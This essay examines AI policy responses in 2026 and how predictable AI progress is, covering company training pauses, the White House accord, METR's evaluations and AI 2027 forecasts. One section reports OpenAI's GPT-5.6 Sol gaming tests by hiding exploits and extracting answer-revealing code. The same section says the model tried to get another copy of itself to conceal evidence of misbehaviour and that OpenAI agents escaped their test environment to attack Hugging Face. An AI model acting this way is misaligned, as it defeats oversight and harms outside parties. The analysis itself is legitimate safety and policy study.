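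Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reports that both networks' television and digital ads largely avoided mentioning AI, so voters would have learned little about it from them. The strategists who paid for the ads apparently thought other subjects would sway more voters.

The result did not change Trump's position. Three days after the election, he said he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and promised to work with states that wanted to get rich from it, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

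### The record so far

| Date | Response | Main trigger | Binding | Effect on frontier development | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Incident and ability | No | Direct | 5 weeks from the attack |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces that it has suspended some tests and training | Probably incidents | No | Direct | A month from disclosing its breaches |
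| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | Ability and incident | No | Depends on others | 2 months from the attack |
| Late September | OpenAI stops its strongest models for 11 days | Incident | No | Direct | Days |
| Late September | US and China agree on a dialogue and incident channel | Unclear | No | None | 4 months from resumed talks |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Behaviour in tests | No | Delays a release | Unknown |
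| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Probably incidents | No | Through audits | 11 weeks from the attack, with auditors due after 24 |
| 3 November | Data-centre opponents win 40 of 41 local contests | Local costs | Varies | Indirect | Varies |
| 9 November | Senate advances a bill that includes protection for electricity customers | Local costs | Not yet law | Indirect | 2 months from introduction |
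| 16 November | Commerce Department restricts rented chips | Rivalry with China | Yes | Direct, in China | Unclear, as the loophole was old |
| 30 November | Amodei's essay describes Anthropic's delay to pretraining | Anticipated risk | No | Direct | None, if no incident caused it |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Anticipated risk | Yes | Disclosure and reporting | 18 months from passage |

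The responses that directly slowed American developers were all non-binding. The table's only binding rule for American developers comes from a law passed a year before the Hugging Face attack.

### Unprecedented action or voluntary promises

An optimist can reasonably call this record remarkable. Two companies competing to lead a very profitable industry both delayed training, and their chief executives asked for limits on their own work. A president who dislikes regulation obtained a promise of outside auditors within 11 weeks of the attack. The AI systems' ability was at least part of the reason in several cases, and Anthropic acted twice without waiting for an incident. On this reading, near-human AI led to a response that even the most careful arguments about danger had not brought about in the preceding decade.

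Some of these responses had precedents, however. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including outside testing. Three months later President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests to the government, under a law that let officials compel them. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The federal government therefore had more legal power over American developers in 2024, when the models were much weaker, than at the end of 2026. The new response was that companies stopped training their best models because of how those models had behaved.

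The pessimistic reading is that incidents and electricity bills caused most of what happened, and that the results were mostly voluntary or local. It explains the timing better, because abilities rose throughout the year while restraints weakened until July and then multiplied in the ten weeks after the attack. It also explains why the companies' pauses were short and their product launches continued. But it does not fit Anthropic's Mythos and November delays. The two readings also overlap, because greater ability contributed both to the incidents and to the demand for data centres.

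If the models' abilities drive the response, restraints should tighten in 2027 as the models improve, even without a serious incident. If incidents drive it, a year without a serious one would let the pauses lapse and the accord become a formality. In that case, better safeguards would remove the pressure for binding rules by preventing incidents.

### Why one year in one country cannot decide

Almost all the events that could have changed people's behaviour happened within about five months. The attack on Hugging Face and the first evidence of Astra's hacking ability came within weeks of each other, in the middle of an election campaign and shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. OpenAI cited both in a single announcement, so nobody can know how it would have responded to either one alone.

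This record also fits both views fairly well. Suppose a year roughly like 2026 had a 60% chance of happening if AI ability drives policy, and an 80% chance if incidents and local costs do. Someone who began undecided between the two should then put about 57% on incidents and local costs, only slightly more than the 50% they started with.

The United States is an unusual case because it is home to most of the leading developers, its president opposed a slowdown, and its federal system lets towns vote on data centres while Congress does not act. A government with no AI industry to protect might regulate sooner, or it might not regulate at all because it could not influence the developers. Europe's AI Act reached its enforcement stage that summer, but the timetable had been fixed two years earlier, so this is not evidence of a reaction to the summer's events.

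It is also early to count the lack of a federal law against the hopeful view, since less than five months passed between the attack and the start of December. Even after Sputnik, when the government responded quickly, it took almost a year to create NASA. By the summer of 2027 it should be clear whether the companies hired real auditors, whether the White House made any part of the accord binding, and whether Congress passed some version of the FRONTIER Act.

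Comparing countries would help more than another year of American news. Most governments have access to much the same models and read about the same incidents, but they differ in how many data centres they have, when they hold elections and how much their economies depend on AI companies. If countries without America's local disputes also adopted binding rules as the models improved, the models' growing ability would be the more likely cause of those rules. A long period of rapid progress without a public incident would be nearly as informative, provided companies reported incidents honestly.

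## Whether the path to more capable systems becomes easier to predict

Governments could prepare for the next AI systems without waiting for an incident if researchers could predict when AI will reach a given ability, what form the systems and their dangers will take, and how people will react. A near-human period could make one of these easier to predict and another harder.

### Studying systems that resemble the dangerous ones

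Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe early safety work as nearsighted because nobody knows what form advanced AI will take, so work on a particular design may turn out to be useless. During a slow takeoff, researchers would understand the threat much better and could aim their work at it, which might make that work several times more valuable. Suppose 100 researchers divide their time equally among five possible designs, and companies eventually build only one of them. Only a fifth of the researchers' work is useful. If they know the design in advance, they can all work on it and do five times as much useful work.

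Some designs would also be much harder to study than others. Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. They expected it to be harder to understand and control than a system with a clearer internal structure, although its opacity might keep it from improving itself quickly. Nobody could know in 2014 whether to prepare for it, but researchers in 2026 know that the leading systems are large language models that write out much of their reasoning as text, and they can run experiments on them.

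Some of these experiments gave useful warnings. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that gave away the answer. OpenAI also told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Readers of METR's post would have known what sort of behaviour to watch for, although the post didn't predict an attack.

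This kind of evidence may become harder to interpret as models improve. METR found the open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. A test that finds no misbehaviour would then be consistent with both a safe model and a deceptive one. METR thinks that distinguishing between the two requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in an ordinary pre-release test.

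The next systems may also be harder to study than today's, because they may no longer reason in English. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025 and Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes such a change. In it, thousands of AI researchers help a fictional company, OpenBrain, build a model that reasons in long lists of numbers. These lists can carry over 1,000 times more information than English, but people can't read them and have to ask the model for a summary. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept that this may not happen, and think misalignment would be much easier to notice if it didn't.

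Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument therefore depends on how similar later systems are to near-human ones. A few years of experiments could be very valuable if people keep building larger versions of the same design, but some of that work could go out of date within months if AI redesigns its successors.

### What steady trends can predict

AI progress has been regular enough in recent years to make extrapolation reasonable. In August 2026 AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, put the frontier at 161 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its growth at about 15 points a year. Time horizons have also risen steadily. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) gives them as about 30 seconds in 2022, four minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and six hours in 2025. They grew between eightfold and tenfold each year, which is a doubling about every 3.8 months.

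Year-ahead forecasts of AI benchmark results have been fairly good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI and worried about it. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Some questions have two starting values because OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, around the time of the survey.

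| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
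| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Among the benchmarks, it was furthest off on Cybench, partly because many forecasters thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Nobody could settle a similar question about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category from its safety rules.

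Accurate forecasts for the next year do not show who is right about the next decade. Survey respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 did about as well at near-term forecasting as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores reveal about AI's ability to replace a professional. Clark's regular series of time horizons has the same limitation.

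Longer forecasting records are mixed. The annual State of AI Report graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, a success rate of 57% if partly right forecasts get half credit. But forecasters can raise their success rate by choosing easier questions, so this figure means little unless we know how well others would have done on the same questions.

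### Why the trend may change

*AI 2027* expects its own forecasting method to stop working once AI begins to speed up AI research. It describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as more solid than the rest, partly because it could extend straight lines for computing power and benchmark scores. It calls the dynamics after that "inherently much less predictable". In its scenario, AI goes during 2027 from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all people at all tasks. It says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from about ten weeks, which is too short for ordinary legislation, to five years, which is long enough for a fast legislature to act.

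The uncertainty comes from a feedback loop in which better AI helps researchers build better AI. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a paper on this loop by nine economists, two of them at METR. The least certain part of their models is how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Progress could accelerate and then slow for lack of data, computing power or experiments, or because the gains were confined to research skills. The economists found no overwhelming evidence for any of these limits and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

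Small errors in measuring the loop in which AI improvements lead to further improvements can cause very large errors in a forecast. Suppose each improvement leads to another that is a fixed fraction of its size. If the fraction is 0.8, the improvements add up to five times the first one. If it is 0.9, they add up to ten times the first, and if it is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Someone who estimates the fraction at 0.9, give or take 0.1, therefore can't tell whether the total will be five times the first improvement or unlimited.

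The wider economy can strengthen the loop, because higher output pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if these effects together overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning unlimited growth in a finite time. The simulation is weak evidence about dates, but it shows how modest automation outside software could change the result.

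Public measures may also be late to show an acceleration. Epoch's index was rising at a steady rate in August, but METR estimated in October that scores on Anthropic's internal index had been rising almost twice as fast as before. Anthropic may be unusual, or its index may measure something different. But if AI speeds up research inside companies first, outsiders who extrapolate from released models will learn of the acceleration after the companies do.

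### When the tests run out

Forecasters also need to know how capable today's systems are, and this has become harder to measure. METR already considered readings above 16 hours unreliable when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's cheating then made the result depend on a scoring rule:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
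| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. The upper end of the widest interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was sensible, but because the judgement relied partly on the trend, the result cannot be used as independent evidence that the trend continued.

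Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought it was not unreasonable to expect horizons of about 100 hours by the end of 2026, according to Clark. METR's tasks in the middle of the year were too short to check this. The longer tasks it added in November should help, but calibrating them takes a lot of work, because somebody has to spend 100 hours on a 100-hour task to measure how long it takes a person.

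### When people react to the forecast

People can also change the path that researchers are trying to predict. AI Futures Project admitted in August that it had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for political slowdowns. It now assumes that AI development goes as fast as technically possible. That makes its forecasts easier to interpret but harder to check, because companies had already paused some training by the end of the year. If a milestone arrives a year late after several pauses, forecasters can disagree about whether the pauses delayed it or the original forecast was wrong.

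Publicity can also speed up development. Cotton-Barratt and Ord worried that drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI could encourage people to build it and cause a faster takeoff. A forecaster who understood the technology perfectly would still have to guess whether governments would respond to her forecast by restricting training or by racing to develop AI.

### Whether forecasts have converged

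If near-human AI made timing easier to predict, forecasters should gradually agree more and revise their dates less. The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions, so its record is a partial test. Its main milestone is the automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors' median forecasts for a milestone similar to the automated coder, but somewhat harder, ranged from 2028 to 2030. Their forecasts moved later during 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Forecasts in August were slightly earlier still. After more than a year of rapid progress, the forecasts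 were roughly back to their original dates, and Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed by about two years.

Some of the revision came from better data. New models and an updated set of tests led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. But he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. Measuring current models' time horizons more accurately cannot establish how long a horizon an automated coder would need.

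AI Futures Project therefore added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI's help. The method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

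The forecast depends heavily on the uplift estimate. Anthropic employees surveyed in April reported an average uplift of 4, which would leave about 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, based on a METR study, would leave about 44. He has reasons to doubt both figures, since employees probably overestimate their own uplift and developers who expected AI to help were less likely to join METR's study. Even so, the forecast is very uncertain, because changing this one input can move it by two and a half years.

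The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. All three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledged that their existing views might have influenced their choices. Agreement between separate teams that hadn't seen each other's estimates would be much stronger evidence.

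AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should, on average, reduce uncertainty about when an automated coder will arrive, but could easily increase it. If the coder starts to look further away, its possible arrival dates spread over more years. The group also expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in later years, so if the coder hasn't arrived by the expected date, it could take much longer.

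Other forecasts are hard to compare because forecasters were asked different questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of experts who were asked to forecast three or more years ahead. The average expert thought 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. After criticism, the institute stopped presenting this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. An expert could answer 23% while being certain that 23 out of 100 colleagues would choose that scenario, or while thinking there was a 23% chance that all of them would. The question also allows for experts still disagreeing in 2030 about what has already happened.

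The forecasting site Metaculus avoids some of this ambiguity by using precise tests, but these may be too narrow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a question on which forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, with parity defined as performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters could agree on that date and still disagree about when AI would replace a professional.

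### How the detailed scenarios have done

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. By August the group put the figure at 70% to 90%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, about a year before Kokotajlo's April median forecast.

These grades also depend on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew slightly faster than a typical trajectory from the group's 2025 model (1.04 times the pace), but much more slowly than the graph the group had published, which contained an error (0.66 times the pace). Even with this method, the group expected that it would be hard to know by the end of 2026 whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

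*AI 2027* did worse on competition between companies. It put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group judged in early 2026 that the top American companies were within about two months of each other. Another scorecard, *Situational Awareness* (2026), grades a 2024 essay of the same name, which predicted AGI by 2027. It counts three major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one as clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade. Predictions about who will have advanced AI matter a great deal to policy, because a rule designed for three companies may not work for thirty.

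### Whether slow adoption would help

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly even when a technology improves quickly. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to raise measured productivity, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

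They support one part of the hopeful view, writing that people will be better able to anticipate what comes next once AI far more advanced than today's exists. They compare forecasting beyond that point now to foreseeing computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. But their argument is that forecasting gets easier closer to the event, and they do not expect a fast takeoff, so it gives little reassurance to someone who thinks the next stage could arrive in months.

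Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing slow change with predictable change. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI's abilities are easier to predict than its social effects, which depend on how people use it. Most observers did not expect chatbots to become companions to so many people or to contribute to what the press calls "AI psychosis". Many did expect AI to manipulate elections soon, which had not happened when the guide was written. They think nobody can foresee AI's social effects three to five years ahead, even if AI stops improving.

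Near-human AI might help people make better forecasts, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that it would help much with politics. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because good data and simple tools already let those teams get close to the limit of how well such events can be predicted. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objects that evolution had no reason to bring human forecasting near that limit. They reply that human ability includes the use of tools, so better AI would improve the human teams too. If they are right, it will remain somewhat uncertain how voters or governments will react, however capable AI becomes.

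They propose relying less on prediction. They want institutions that can respond to harms nobody foresaw, and better measurement of what AI is doing now. They plan to turn their set of agent tests into an early-warning system that shows when AI has crossed a threshold for large real-world effects. Such a system would help governments even if forecasters never agreed, but only if the effects came slowly enough to leave time to respond after the warning.

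### Predictions about the public

Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts were also more accurate about technology than about society. In 2021 he predicted, year by year, how AI would develop up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, much of this proved right, though AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years sooner than he expected. The rise he predicted in AI-generated propaganda didn't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate and his social ones mostly wrong in direction, which they say he conceded.

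*AI 2027* predicted a protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington in late 2026. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports two demonstrations earlier that year, a march past AI companies' offices that drew up to 500 people by the organisers' count and a protest of 200 people against data centres in Virginia. These took place too early to refute the prediction, but a protest in Washington would have had to be at least 20 times as large as either to fulfil it.

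Hostility to AI also took other forms. In April, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* that it was starting to turn violent. Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI* describes petrol bombs thrown at chief executives' homes and shots fired at councilmen's doors, and reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 48 data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025. A record 20 more were cancelled in the first quarter of 2026, according to the same article. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that AI would be unpopular and that people would fear for their jobs, but a count of protesters in Washington would miss most of what opponents achieved locally.

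In its August review, the group called the public salience of AI its biggest predictive error. It said AI did seem much more salient than a year earlier, and that it might have chosen the wrong measure. This defence is reasonable. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other. A question about the single most important problem would hardly register that rise.

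The forecasters in Epoch's review made a similar mistake when they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the top problem by the end of 2025. They overestimated how quickly people would make AI a political priority, even though they underestimated how quickly people would pay for it, predicting only about half of the companies' actual revenue. One forecaster's median for December 2026 was again 2%, with a middle range of 1% to 7%, while Gallup's figure in September was still 1%.

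Other predictions in *AI 2027* are not due yet. In the scenario, AI rises from fifth to second among the American administration's priorities in February 2027, and by July, 25% of people approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. Companies that have fallen behind then ask for regulation to slow the leader. In reality, the heads of the leading companies called for slower progress in September 2026. The scenario also had China nationalising its AI research by mid-2026, but AI Futures Project thinks this has not happened.

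These mistakes also affect forecasts of timing, because companies and governments decide how fast to build AI partly by watching voters and each other. A researcher might correctly predict how much computing power a new model needs and what it could do, but still get the timing wrong by a year because she did not expect its developer to stop training it.
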